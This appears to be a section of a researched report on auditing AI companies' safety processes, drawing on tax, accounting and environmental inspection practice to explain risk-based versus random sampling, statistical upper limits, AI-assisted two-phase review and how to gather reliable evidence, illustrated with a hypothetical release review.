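The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs two kinds of audit. Its operational audits target returns that a scoring model rates as likely to need a significant correction. It also audits about 15,000 returns a year, drawn at random within groups of taxpayers. The IRS uses these random audits, not the operational ones, to estimate how much tax people fail to pay and to build the scoring model.

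*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested what would happen if one set of audits had to do both jobs. The study treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population, because the correct answer for each return was already known. In each simulated year, a selection method could choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns, received the results a year later, and then had to estimate the average correction for the whole population. All methods chose at random for the first two years because they had no earlier results to learn from. The researchers repeated the exercise 20 times on different subsets of the data.

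| Method | Unpaid tax found | Audits with almost no correction (under $200) | Average error of the population estimate | Spread of the error between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted correction | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8 points |
| Random | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7 points |
| Mixed (known chances, higher for riskier returns) | $41.5 million | 37.6% | 0.4% | 31.0 points |

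Targeted selection recovered over three times as much money as random selection and audited fewer honest taxpayers. But its estimate for the whole population was off by 16.4% on average across the runs, even though a statistical model used 500 pieces of information from each return to predict the results for unaudited returns. Scaling up directly from the audited returns would have been far less accurate, because they yielded about $8,100 each, compared with $2,400 for randomly selected returns.

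The random estimates were nearly right on average, but they were scattered because 600 returns is a small sample when corrections vary so much. The mixed method shows that an organisation can pursue both aims. It gave up about $2 million of the $43.6 million and removed nearly all of the systematic error, although any one of its estimates could be far off. Picking only about a tenth of the returns at random reduced the average error from 16.4% to 6.1%.

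The argument about safety processes depends on the premise that higher-ranked items are more likely to be faulty. This was true of tax returns, where about 63% of the targeted returns needed a correction of at least $200, compared with 47% of the random ones. But the ranking was much better at finding large errors than at separating returns with errors from returns without them. A ranking of safety processes by expected harm may well have the same weakness.

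Tax is also a favourable case for risk ranking because the researchers could train their model on the results of thousands of audits. A company's first ranking of its safety processes is usually based on a few people's judgement, with no audit results to test it against.

### Inspections of audit firms

The PCAOB inspects the work of accounting firms by choosing some of their finished audits and checking parts of them. It chooses most of them for their risk, some at random, and a few through a "target team" that looks into a current topic. The most serious kind of finding is that the firm did not have enough evidence to support its audit opinion. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) and PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) contain enough detail to compare the audits it chose for their risk with all the others:

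| Inspection year and firm | Serious findings among risk-based selections | Serious findings among random and target-team selections |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, Deloitte | 9 of 42 (21%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| 2023, KPMG | 11 of 43 (26%) | 4 of 15 (27%) |
| 2024, KPMG | 12 of 48 (25%) | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| 2025, Deloitte | 3 of 48 (6%) | 0 of 16 (0%) |
| 2025, KPMG | 8 of 48 (17%) | 0 of 16 (0%) |

In 2023, audits chosen for their risk had no higher a fault rate than audits chosen by other methods. In 2025, all 11 faulty audits were among those chosen for risk. The chance of that would have been about 4% if the fault rates had really been equal, so the ranking probably had some predictive value that year, though the numbers are small and the right-hand column mixes random choices with a few deliberate ones. But anyone who inspected only the risky audits in 2023 and assumed the others were better would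 have been wrong at both firms.

The PCAOB does not extend these results to audits it did not select. Its reports state that the selected audits are not a representative sample of a firm's work, and its inspection procedures for 2026 add that a report gives no assurance about faults it does not describe. The Center for Audit Quality, the accounting profession's policy group, likewise tells readers of its *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021) not to extrapolate to the hundreds or thousands of other audits a firm performs.

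The regulator has known about the gap since at least 2015, when its chairman, James Doty, asked whether some random selection would allow better inferences about how widespread the faults are (Whitehouse, 2015). At the firms it inspects annually, the share of inspected audits selected at random rose from 15% in 2018 to 22% in 2019. At Deloitte and KPMG it was 19% in 2025, or 12 audits at each firm. Even if inspectors found no faults in those 12, the fault rate among the firm's other audits could still be substantial.

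Even the results for the inspected audits can be hard to interpret. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), the share of inspected audits with serious findings at the four largest firms fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young it fell from 37% to 5% in two years. The author thinks luck cannot explain the fall and doubts that the firms improved so quickly. The author suspects that the regulator has become more lenient, but admits that this is speculation. The post calls for Congress to ask whether the PCAOB changed how it selects audits.

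An AI safety auditor with 20 good results out of 20 should consider the same explanations. The processes may be good, the reviewers may have been too lenient, or the selection may have favoured processes that were likely to pass.

### Plant inspections in Gujarat

Targeting can be worthwhile even when the inspector knows little. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of industrial plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance at these plants rose only slightly.

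Duflo and colleagues suspected that the random visits were going to the wrong plants. They modeled how the regulator chose plants when free to choose, and estimated that the visits it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. They also found that the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted.

These two findings are compatible. A regulator that can recognise some of the worst polluters will do more good by visiting them than by visiting plants at random, even if it misjudges many of the others. But it does not visit the plants it misjudges, so it learns little about them from its visits. Similarly, starting with the top group may be the best use of an auditor's first 20 weeks and still leave the auditor knowing almost nothing about the rest.

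The threefold figure measures how much the plants cleaned up, not how many violations the inspectors found. It also comes from a model rather than a direct comparison, so it deserves less weight than the experiment. It strongly supports targeting as a way to reduce harm, but it does not support projecting the results down the ranking.

### How a company responds to the ranking

A safety process is still running when the auditor ranks it, unlike a tax return, which is finished before the IRS scores it. The people who run the process can therefore react. If they expect the auditor to review some processes and not others, they have a reason to treat the two groups differently.

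Accounting firms appear to shift effort toward audits that are likely to be inspected. Brant Christensen, Nathan Newton and Mike Wilkins studied more than 20,000 company-years between 2010 and 2019, using a model that predicted how likely the PCAOB was to inspect each audit. The University of Kansas' *PCAOB risk-based inspection consequences evaluated using new model* reports that auditors were stricter about a client's internal controls when an inspection was likely, and that those clients were less likely to have to correct their accounts later. In small offices, which have fewer staff to reassign, the audits with a low chance of inspection got worse.

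Wilkins regards the results as support for risk-based inspection, since the riskiest audits improve. That is a fair reading if the aim is to improve those audits. But the finding about small offices is bad news for anyone drawing conclusions about the rest, because the pressure that improved the likely targets seems to have harmed the others. The study did not assign inspections at random, so other differences between clients may explain part of the pattern. If the finding is right, though, good results at the top of the ranking can accompany worse results further down.

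Extra effort on the riskiest audits may also help to explain the 2023 inspection results. If firms worked harder on those audits, the effort could have offset the extra difficulty and left the fault rates equal. However, a ranking with no predictive value would produce the same figures, and the inspection reports alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

Small teams at an AI company are in a similar position to the small offices. Suppose the four engineers who maintain the test environments learn in March that the auditor will review the biological weapons tests in June. They may spend the spring rebuilding those tests and postpone maintenance on a dozen others. In June the auditor finds an excellent process, but the other dozen tests are in worse condition than they were in March.

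Companies will often have that much warning. Under the internal audit plans described earlier, a board committee approves in advance which processes the team will review and when. External auditors also have to arrange access and interviews. By contrast, a firm that the PCAOB inspects cannot influence which audits the inspectors choose, and those audits are normally complete, so it can no longer improve the work. The Center for Audit Quality says the PCAOB increased random selections partly to make inspections less predictable and so encourage good work throughout a firm.

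*AS 1105* warns that people may perform a procedure differently when they are observed, and that an observation is evidence only about the moment when it takes place. For example, staff may spend two careful days on a release review while the auditor watches, but normally finish one in 20 minutes.

The auditor can reduce these effects in several ways:

- examine records from before the company knew about the audit, and compare them with later ones;
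- look at when staff last changed the written procedure, and ask why if the change came just after the auditor announced the selection;
- keep part of the selection secret until the review begins, including some processes from the remainder;
- ask which people moved onto the top group before the review and what work they left behind.

Preparing for an audit can be honest. Staff who hear that an audit is coming may find a real fault and fix it properly, which is one of the benefits of auditing. The auditor should then report the process as adequate. But it was inadequate until staff expected an audit, and nobody expects one of the other 100 processes, so similar faults may remain in them.

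The auditor should therefore record the top group's condition both at the review and before the company knew which processes were selected. Suppose staff repaired 5 of the 20 processes after learning of the selection. All 20 are now adequate, but only 15 were adequate under the company's normal treatment, so 15 out of 20 is the better figure for judging the remainder. Even if the remainder is no worse than the top group was before the repairs, as many as 25 of its 100 processes could be inadequate.

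## Drawing a random sample from the lower-ranked processes

So far the auditor has examined none of the 100 processes in the remainder. The standard remedy is to examine a random sample of them and apply the results to the remainder alone. The auditor still reviews the whole top group.

Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, items that the auditor examines in full are not part of the population for sampling. Every remaining item should have a chance of selection. The auditor projects the sample results only to these remaining items, then adds any errors found in the fully examined items without projecting them.

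AICPA's *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, contains a worked case. An auditor named Stein checks the prices of about 2,700 inventory items, which the company values at $3.2 million. Stein examines all 9 items above $4,500 and a sample of 200 from the rest. One of the 9 is overstated by $2,000, and this counts as $2,000 and no more. The 5 errors in the sample stand for others that Stein didn't see, so they project to $14,394. The total of $16,394, plus an allowance of $21,222 for an unlucky draw, stays below the $45,000 of error that Stein had decided to tolerate. (The allowance is fairly small because Stein, who also relied on other tests, accepted a 30% risk of wrongly passing the account.)

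Another example in the guide shows when an auditor can skip the sample. In one year, a company buys 5 large pieces of equipment for $1.6 million and 400 small ones for $400,000. An auditor who checks the 5 large items has covered 80% of the $2 million total. But whether to sample the other 400 depends on the risk of a serious error among them, not on the 80% already covered. The auditor can skip them if any error there would be too small to matter, or if other procedures already provide enough evidence about them. An auditor who knows only the names and ranks of 100 safety processes, and suspects that they hold a large share of the risk, can't skip them for either reason.

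The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government, also says in its *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) that the auditor should record whether each selection is a statistical sample, a representative sample without a statistical projection, or a selection that is neither representative nor projectable. The top group belongs in the last category. For such a selection, the auditor should also write down the risk in the untested items and why the work done is enough.

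### Clean results in a large population

The calculation is easiest for a very large population, such as every release in several years of deployment logs. Suppose staff skipped a control in a share *p* of the releases. The chance that one randomly chosen release is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor wants the smallest *n* that brings this chance down to 5% or less. If *p* is 5%:

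- 0.95^58 = 0.0510
- 0.95^59 = 0.0485

So 59 clean releases are enough, because if the true deviation rate were 5% or more, the auditor would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no deviations. The PCAOB's example of 60 clean items, mentioned earlier, is the same calculation with one more item than needed.

Before drawing the sample, the auditor has to choose the highest rate that would still be acceptable, which auditors call the tolerable rate. The AICPA guide gives these sample sizes for 95% confidence when the auditor expects no deviations:

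| Tolerable rate | Clean items needed |
|---|---|
| 2% | 149 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 20% | 14 |

Dividing 3 by the tolerable rate gives nearly the same numbers, which is handy in a meeting.

Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed the four largest accounting firms and two others. The five that gave figures set tolerable deviation rates between 5% and 10% and usually planned for no deviations. Those settings require between 22 items (for a 10% tolerable rate at 90% confidence) and 59 items (for 5% at 95%). The GAO manual sets a minimum of 45 items for a control test, enough for a 5% rate at 90% confidence. Under the PCAOB standard, a tolerable rate of 5% or less may be reasonable when the auditor relies on the sample alone, and 10% or more when there is other evidence.

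An AI safety auditor shouldn't simply apply these figures to the remainder, because they are rates of deviation. Accountants can tolerate some deviations because a payment without the required signature is often still correct. An inadequate process is usually more serious than one missed signature, since its fault may affect the result every time staff use it. There is no established tolerable rate for inadequate safety processes, so the auditor and the board committee have to choose one, preferably before anyone has seen a result.

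### Twenty of a hundred

In a population of 100, each review noticeably changes what is left. Suppose 13 of the 100 processes are inadequate. The chance that the first one drawn is adequate is 87/100. If it is, 86 of the remaining 99 are adequate, so the chance for the next one is 86/99. The chance that all 20 are adequate is:

(87/100) × (86/99) × (85/98) × … × (68/81) = 4.4%

Statisticians call this the hypergeometric distribution. With *D* inadequate processes and *n* reviews, the chance of a clean sample is C(100 − *D*, *n*) / C(100, *n*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The auditor tries one value of *D* after another:

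- if 11 are inadequate, the chance of 20 clean reviews is 7.4%;
- if 12 are inadequate, it is 5.7%;
- if 13 are inadequate, it is 4.4%.

At 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out 13 or more but not 12, so the upper limit is 12.

The best single estimate from a clean sample is still zero inadequate processes, so the upper limit of 12 doesn't mean that 12 are probably inadequate. The 95% describes the method. Auditors who always calculate the limit this way will, on average, set it too low in at most one audit in twenty.

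After the review of the top group alone, anywhere from 16.7% to 100% of the 120 processes could be adequate. If 20 random reviews from the remaining 100 also find no faults, the auditor can be 95% confident that at least 88 of those 100 are adequate. Together with the 20 in the top group, that makes at least 108 of 120, or 90%. The random sample narrows the range to 10 points with 40 reviews in all, instead of the 108 calculated earlier, without assuming anything about whether the ranking works. But the auditor accepts a 5% risk of an unlucky draw, in addition to the risk that reviewers overlook faults.

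Further reductions cost more and more:

| Random reviews, all clean | Upper limit among the 100 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24 |
| 20 | 12 |
| 30 | 8 |
| 39 | 5 |
| 63 | 2 |
| 78 | 1 |
| 95 | 0 |

If each review takes a week, one team would need about nine months after finishing the top group to bring the upper limit on inadequate processes down to 5. An auditor with only 20 weeks in total could review the top 10 processes and a random 10 of the other 110. If all 10 in the random sample were adequate, the upper limit would be 27 of the 110. That limit is weak, but the original plan of reviewing the top 20 gave no limit for the rest. Whether it is worth reviewing ranks 11 to 20 only if they are drawn depends on how much harm those processes could do.

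### Why "none" costs so much

To rule out even one inadequate process among 100 with 95% confidence, the auditor must review 95, because a single inadequate process has a 5% chance of being among the 5 left over. The proportion is the same at any size, so ruling out one wrong invoice among 10,000 would take 9,500 checks.

Financial auditors rarely try this because they usually want a rate, and the size of the population hardly affects how many items they need for that. The AICPA guide treats any population above 5,000 as infinite. In one of its examples, where the auditor expects a 1% deviation rate and tolerates 5%, the sample falls from 93 items for a very large population to 64 for a population of 100. A sample of 59 invoices from a million is therefore reasonable, because the invoices resemble one another and the auditor may only need to know that the rate is below 5%.

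Five per cent of 100 safety processes is five processes. A fault in one that protects backup copies of the model weights could matter far more than a fault in one that handles reports of misuse. The auditor therefore cares about the individual processes and would like a limit close to zero, but with so few processes, that means reviewing most of them.

Animal health inspectors do the same arithmetic. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* gives the example of a shipment of 100 salamanders, 3 of them infected. Even with a perfect test, an inspector would have to swab 63 to have a 95% chance of including an infected one. Absolute certainty that none is infected would require a perfect test of every animal, according to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*.

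Inspectors therefore choose a "design prevalence", an infection rate they want to be able to detect. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* states the resulting conclusion as 95% confidence that the true rate is below the design prevalence. For a contagious disease, this can be a good substitute for "none", because an infection that has been in a herd for some time has usually reached more than one animal. A badly written approval rule usually doesn't spread to other processes, unless several share it, so "fewer than 10% are inadequate" is a much poorer substitute for "none" in an AI company than the equivalent claim is in a herd.

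### Equal chances for every process

The auditor can use simple random sampling, numbering the processes ranked 21 to 120 and having a computer pick 20 of them. Every process has a one-in-five chance of selection, so each one picked represents five. The main advantage of this method is that a sceptical reader can check it.

Some auditors instead use haphazard selection, picking items by hand while trying to avoid any pattern. The PCAOB standard allows this, as did five of the six firms in the survey by Christensen and colleagues. Only one of the five asked for a larger sample when auditors used it. Christensen and colleagues cite some evidence that auditors struggle to pick without bias. The AICPA guide rules the method out for statistical sampling because nobody can calculate the chance of drawing a given sample. There is no good reason to use it with 100 numbered processes.

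The auditor must then keep to the processes drawn. If a manager asks to swap one for another because the person who runs it is on leave, and the auditor agrees, the company has begun to choose its own sample. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor who can't examine a selected item by any suitable procedure ordinarily counts it as a deviation. This removes the incentive to lose a file that would show a failure, though it may seem harsh on a company that has lost one honestly.

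A random sample can also miss entire teams. If the lower-ranked processes belong to ten teams with ten processes each, each team has a 9.5% chance of having no processes in the sample, so the sample will miss about one team on average.

### Sampling within teams

To prevent such gaps, the auditor can use stratified sampling, which means dividing the remainder into groups and sampling within each one. The groups could be teams or functions, such as testing, security and incident response. Under the PCAOB standard, the auditor projects the errors in each group separately and adds up the projections.

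Suppose the auditor draws a stratified sample of two processes from each of the ten teams. This works especially well if the faults are concentrated. If one team has 8 inadequate processes and the other teams have none, a simple random sample of 20 has a 15.6% chance of missing all 8. The stratified sample has a 2.2% chance, because it misses them only if it contains that team's two adequate processes.

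If the faults are spread evenly, stratifying is slightly worse, with an upper limit of 13 instead of 12 after 20 clean reviews. Most auditors would probably accept that small difference in order to visit every team.

A stratified sample this small gives little information about any one team. If the auditor reviews two of a team's ten processes and finds both adequate, the upper limit for that team is still 7 inadequate processes. The auditor should calculate one limit for the whole sample instead of adding up the ten team limits. Adding them would imply that 70 of the 100 processes could be inadequate, but then finding no inadequate processes in the sample would require extraordinary luck in all ten teams at once.

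### Higher chances for riskier processes

A process ranked 21st probably deserves more attention than one ranked 120th. The auditor could draw 12 of the 20 processes ranked 21 to 40 and 8 of the 80 below them, giving selection chances of 0.6 and 0.1. With the weights described earlier (one divided by the chance of selection), an inadequate process counts as one if it is in the top group, about 1.7 if it is ranked 21 to 40, and ten if it is ranked lower.

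*The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026), a study of what companies write about AI, uses the same structure to check a model's text classifications. It counts 200 passages without weighting and weights another 800 according to their chances of selection.

If all 20 reviews are clean, the two designs support different conclusions:

| | Equal chances | Higher chances near the top |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews in ranks 21 to 40 | About 4 | 12 |
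| Upper limit in ranks 21 to 40 | About 9 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Upper limit in the whole remainder | 12 of 100 | 23 of 100 |

An auditor who wants to know how many processes are inadequate should give each process an equal chance of being selected. The weighted design is often better for estimating how much harm the inadequate processes could do, because it favors the processes that could do the most harm.

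Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, studied a financial version of this problem, estimating what share of a company's recorded money is misstated. If the auditor wants complete certainty, the best method is to check items from the largest downwards and stop when the rest are too small to matter, which is the strongest argument for working down a ranking. But an auditor who accepts a small risk of error, such as 1%, can stop much earlier by drawing items at random with chances proportional to their value. In simulations, this method gave tighter estimates than drawing items with equal chances in all four cases tested, and the advantage was greatest when a few large items held most of the money.

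Unlike the amount printed on an invoice, the "size" of a safety process is a risk score that someone assigned. If the score is too low, the process gets a small chance of selection, and any fault the auditor finds in it gets a large weight. One such fault can change the estimate by ten processes. This is probably why the mixed method in the tax audit study described earlier was nearly right on average but varied widely between runs. The auditor can limit the problem by setting a minimum chance of selection for every process. The minimum must be above zero, because giving some processes no chance of selection would be cut-off sampling.

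### Stopping early

A fixed sample can be wasteful. If the first few reviews go very badly, the auditor already knows that the remainder is in trouble. If only one fault turns up, a somewhat larger sample might still support a useful conclusion. In sequential sampling, the auditor draws the sample in stages and decides after each one whether to continue. The AICPA guide gives a four-stage plan for a control with a tolerable deviation rate of 5%, at 90% confidence:

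| Items examined so far | Accept the control | Draw more | Stop relying on it as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 deviations | 1 to 3 | 4 |
| 101 | 1 | 2 or 3 | 4 |
| 152 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 203 | 3 | – | 4 |

A single sample that allowed no deviations would need 45 items. The plan starts with 50 because it allows sampling to continue after a deviation.

The auditor has to fix such a plan in advance. Two of the firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed let an auditor who finds a deviation double the sample and accept the control if no more turn up. Allowing this after one deviation in 59 items raises the chance of accepting a control that staff skip 5% of the time from 4.8% to 5.6%. The increase is small, but it grows with every further exception the auditor allows.

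Shekhar and colleagues use a more flexible method that lets the auditor stop at any point without weakening the guarantee. They treat the audit as a series of bets. Suppose someone claims that 13 of the 100 processes are inadequate. An opponent starts with $1 and, before each review, bets everything that the process will be adequate, at odds that would be fair if 13 were the true number. Winning the first bet turns the $1 into 100/87 dollars, winning the second multiplies this by 99/86, and so on. After 20 clean reviews, the opponent has $22.56.

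In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in twenty. The auditor can therefore reject 13 at 95% confidence. The opponent would have only $17.44 after betting against 12, so the auditor can't reject 12, which is the same upper limit as before. An opponent who bets everything each time loses all the money at the first inadequate process, so Shekhar and colleagues stake only part of it, which lets the calculation continue after one is found.

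*RiLACS* (2021) applies the same idea to elections, where officials check randomly chosen ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. Its method can use the reported vote totals to end the check significantly earlier than previous methods.

Early stopping suits safety reviews because each one takes so long. A sensible way to organise them is to put all 100 processes into random order and work down the list. If the money runs out after 14 reviews, those 14 are still a random sample, whereas the first 14 from a risk ranking would not be.

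### How many audits it takes to find one failure

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, do a similar calculation for AI companies. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, and they worry that the staff responsible for it no longer understand it. In the audits they propose, an independent auditor picks a piece of research or engineering work, and the people responsible have to explain it without help from AI. The table shows how many such audits are needed to find at least one failure:

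| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance of finding a failure | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The formula is the same one used above for large populations, and a 95% column would list sample sizes of 59, 29 and 11. If 25% of the work would fail, 17 audits per quarter give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, which is enough to trigger closer scrutiny.

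The table rests on the assumptions that auditors choose the work at random, ignoring any signs of risk, and that failures are independent of each other. If auditors draw at random from a fixed list, the detection rates hold even when failures cluster. Independence therefore matters mainly when several audits come from one team or when auditors want to predict next quarter's work.

Random choice is harder to maintain. Bodkin and colleagues are mainly looking for a widespread loss of understanding, for which a 25% failure rate is a reasonable target. When failures are rarer, they say, auditors need to look for signs of risk to find problems early. This is good advice for finding failures, but if auditors choose 17 pieces of work because they look suspicious and all 17 pass, the table no longer gives the chance that they would have found a failure.

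Bodkin and colleagues therefore want part of the budget to go to random or stratified selection. They would let auditors drop a piece of work during preparation if the risk looks low but, as a useful safeguard, require them to carry out every audit selected at random.

Reviewing a random 20 of the remaining 100 processes would have a 90% chance of finding at least one inadequate process if 10 were inadequate, 68% if 5 were, and 20% if only one were.

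### Letting an AI tool read all hundred first

An AI tool could read the documents for all 100 processes in far less time than a human team. If it flagged 10 as doubtful, people could then review those 10 and a random 20 of the other 90. Survey statisticians call this a two-phase design, meaning a quick measurement of many items followed by a slower one of a few.

If the random 20 are all adequate, the auditor repeats the earlier calculation with 90 processes instead of 100. With 11 inadequate processes among the 90, the chance of a clean sample is 5.2%, and with 12 it is 3.9%. The upper limit is therefore 11 of the 90. This holds even if the tool is useless, because the 20 are a random sample of the processes it left unflagged.

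If all 30 reviews had been drawn at random from the 100 processes and had been clean, the upper limit would have been 8. The tool therefore doesn't improve the limit when every review is clean, but it helps find faults. If 10 processes are inadequate and the tool flags 6 of them, the two-phase design will find about 7 of the 10 on average, while 30 purely random reviews would find 3.

As Shekhar and colleagues explain, the auditor shouldn't count the tool's verdict on an unflagged process as a review. The tool's developers trained it on other companies' records from earlier years, so nobody knows in advance how accurate it will be on this company's records.

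Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses human reviews to measure the tool's errors and correct for them. Suppose the tool flags 10 of the 100 processes, so its estimate of the inadequate share is 10%. People then review a random 20 of all 100 and find that the tool wrongly flagged one adequate process and missed two inadequate ones. Its net undercount is one process in 20, or 5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 15%.

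Mozer shows in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) that this formula is the same as one survey statisticians published in 1976. The correction makes the estimate right on average, however poor the tool is. A good tool makes the estimate more precise, because the remaining uncertainty depends on how much the tool's errors vary. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) recommends the same approach for opinion surveys, on the condition that the predictions and the human answers represent the same population.

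In the two-phase design, the tool's predictions cancel out of the estimate. Suppose people confirm 6 of the 10 flagged processes as inadequate and find 1 inadequate process among the random 20, each of which represents 4.5 processes. The auditor can start with the tool's 10 flags, subtract the 4 false alarms and add 4.5 for the processes the tool missed, which gives 10.5. Ignoring the tool's predictions and adding 6 to 4.5 also gives 10.5. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* has the same cancellation and notes that it doesn't show how much predictions help in deciding what to audit.

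One easy mistake is to use the usual formula for the margin of error when the reviewers agree with the tool on every process in the sample. The formula estimates uncertainty from the variation in the tool's observed errors, so with no errors it gives a margin of zero. Twenty agreements can't justify that much confidence, so the auditor should report the hypergeometric limit instead.

The other mistake is to use one correction for every team. Suppose the tool misses more faults in the security team's terse documents than in the product team's long ones. A single correction can give the right total for the company and still make the security team look better than it is. Mozer shows that a larger sample doesn't remove this kind of bias. An auditor who wants to compare teams needs enough human reviews in each one to measure the tool's errors there separately.

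## Examining practice as well as documents

The upper limit of 12 inadequate processes in the remainder holds only if the reviewers recognise every inadequate process they examine. The verdict that all 20 processes in the top group are adequate depends on this too. Reviewers can miss a fault because they look in the wrong place or because they look in the right place and don't notice it. Auditors call this nonsampling risk. It can be reduced by a better review but not by a larger sample, so it matters how the auditor spends the week allotted to each process.

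### Four kinds of evidence

The PCAOB's *AS 1105* describes several ways of gathering evidence. Four of them matter most for safety processes:

| Method | What the auditor does | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks people inside or outside the company | How staff understand the process, and where to look next | People may be mistaken, or careful about what they admit |
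| Inspection | Reads documents and records, or examines equipment | What the rule is, and what staff recorded | Only as reliable as whoever made the record |
| Observation | Watches staff at work | How they carry out the process that day | Covers one occasion, and staff know that someone is watching |
| Reperformance | Carries out the control or test again, independently | Whether the same inputs lead to the same result | Slow, and needs the right model version and settings |

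Under the standard, inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control works, and more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality. If one manager's assurance that staff always run the tests is weak evidence, assurances from ten managers are only slightly better, especially if all ten heard it from the same person.

The standard also has general rules for judging how reliable evidence is. Evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they obtain through someone else. The company's own information is more reliable when the company has good controls over it. An automatic server log is therefore usually better evidence than a form that staff fill in, provided the staff under review can't edit the log.

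### Following one release review

A hypothetical company's release-review policy requires a safety lead to compare dangerous-capability test results with the company's thresholds before each release. The lead may sign off only if the model scores below the thresholds or has extra safeguards.

The auditor starts with the written policy, which is evidence about the design. *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle*, from the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), summarises the regulator's advice on controls in which a manager checks other people's work. The auditor should find out what information the manager uses, how detailed it is, what result would make the manager investigate, and whether the manager has the competence and authority to do so. Here the policy has clear thresholds and the lead has the power to stop a release, but the policy does not require the tested model to have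 the same tools as the released one. This may be a fault in the design, or staff may match the tools by habit.

The auditor next checks the records, listing the year's 30 releases from the deployment log and finding a form for every one, signed before the release. This is good evidence that staff carried out the written procedure. For one release in May, the form shows a score of 31% on the cyberattack test, against a threshold of 40%. An auditor who stopped here would pass the process.

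Interviews can show what the people who signed the documents understood. The auditor speaks separately to the safety lead and to the engineer who ran the test, and asks each to explain the May result. The lead explains the thresholds well but doesn't know which tools the model had during the test. The released model could browse the web, but the engineer says that the tests always run without browsing because the set-up is simpler that way. It also helps to ask the lead when they last delayed a release, and why.

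The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose are a stricter version of this interview, similar to the oral examination of a thesis. Together, the people responsible must show that they thoroughly understand the design and how the work was done, and that they are familiar with the findings. They don't have to explain the internal causes of a model's behavior, since nobody in the industry can do that reliably. Such questions have become more important as AI does more of the work, because a person can approve work without understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that, as of August 2026, its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development work. "Leading" means that the model completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the output.

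The interviews have revealed a likely fault, but the auditor doesn't yet know whether it matters, so the last step is to repeat the test. The auditor first runs the stored May version with the company's original settings, several times because scores vary between runs, and gets about 31%. This shows that the company reported its result honestly. Then the auditor turns on web browsing, which users had but the model the lead approved did not, and gets 46%, which is above the threshold.

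The process is inadequate even though all 30 forms were in order. The repeated test covers only one release, but the engineer's explanation applies to all of them. The auditor should therefore check the settings for the other 29 and repeat more of the tests where the released model had extra tools.

### What complete paperwork leaves out

CAQ told its member firms that checking for a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a control is effective. The auditor needs evidence of what the reviewer did, such as questions sent back to the testing team, a test that someone had to repeat, or a release delayed a week to get an answer. If a safety lead approved all 30 releases without a written question, the auditor can't tell from the approvals alone whether the team's work was excellent or the lead didn't read it.

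Certificates can have the same weakness. Bodkin and colleagues note that auditors who certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, check whether management processes exist but not whether staff understand what they are managing. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold such certificates.

The company also writes the documents and usually chooses which ones to hand over. Under *AS 1105*, an auditor who relies on information from the company should test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over it. For a safety process, the auditor should therefore ask for the whole folder instead of a selection and check it against independent records, as is done for the list of processes.

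Documents may also have been written after the work they describe. Suppose a team releases a model in March and writes the risk assessment in June, when it learns that an audit is coming. The assessment may be accurate, but it can't have influenced the release. Version histories and server timestamps are more reliable evidence of when a document was written than the date typed on its first page. The standard doesn't expect auditors to be experts in detecting forgery, but if something suggests that a document was altered without disclosure, auditors must change their plans and investigate.

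Some controls leave no record. A company might forbid the people who trained a model to approve its release, or allow any engineer to halt a training run that looks dangerous. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, sampling generally doesn't apply to controls that depend on separating people's duties, or to others that leave no documentary evidence. The auditor has no set of records from which to draw a sample of 59, and has to test such a control another way, for instance by logging in with a developer's permissions and trying to approve a release in a test copy of the system. To test whether engineers feel free to halt a run, the auditor can ask several of them privately what happened the last time somebody did.

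If a control should have left a record and the record is missing, the auditor ordinarily counts the item as a deviation, but should also find out why the record is missing. If a file disappeared when the company changed software, the loss may not point to a wider problem. If the only three missing files belong to the year's three most controversial releases, the auditor has a reason to doubt the managers' honesty and the other evidence they supplied.

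A release with no recorded approval may still have been sound, like the unsigned payments mentioned earlier. If the auditor counts it as a deviation, a team that thought hard about a release but forgot the form does worse than one that filled in the form without thinking. An auditor who examines only records therefore encourages better record-keeping, which may or may not improve safety.

### Audits before accidents

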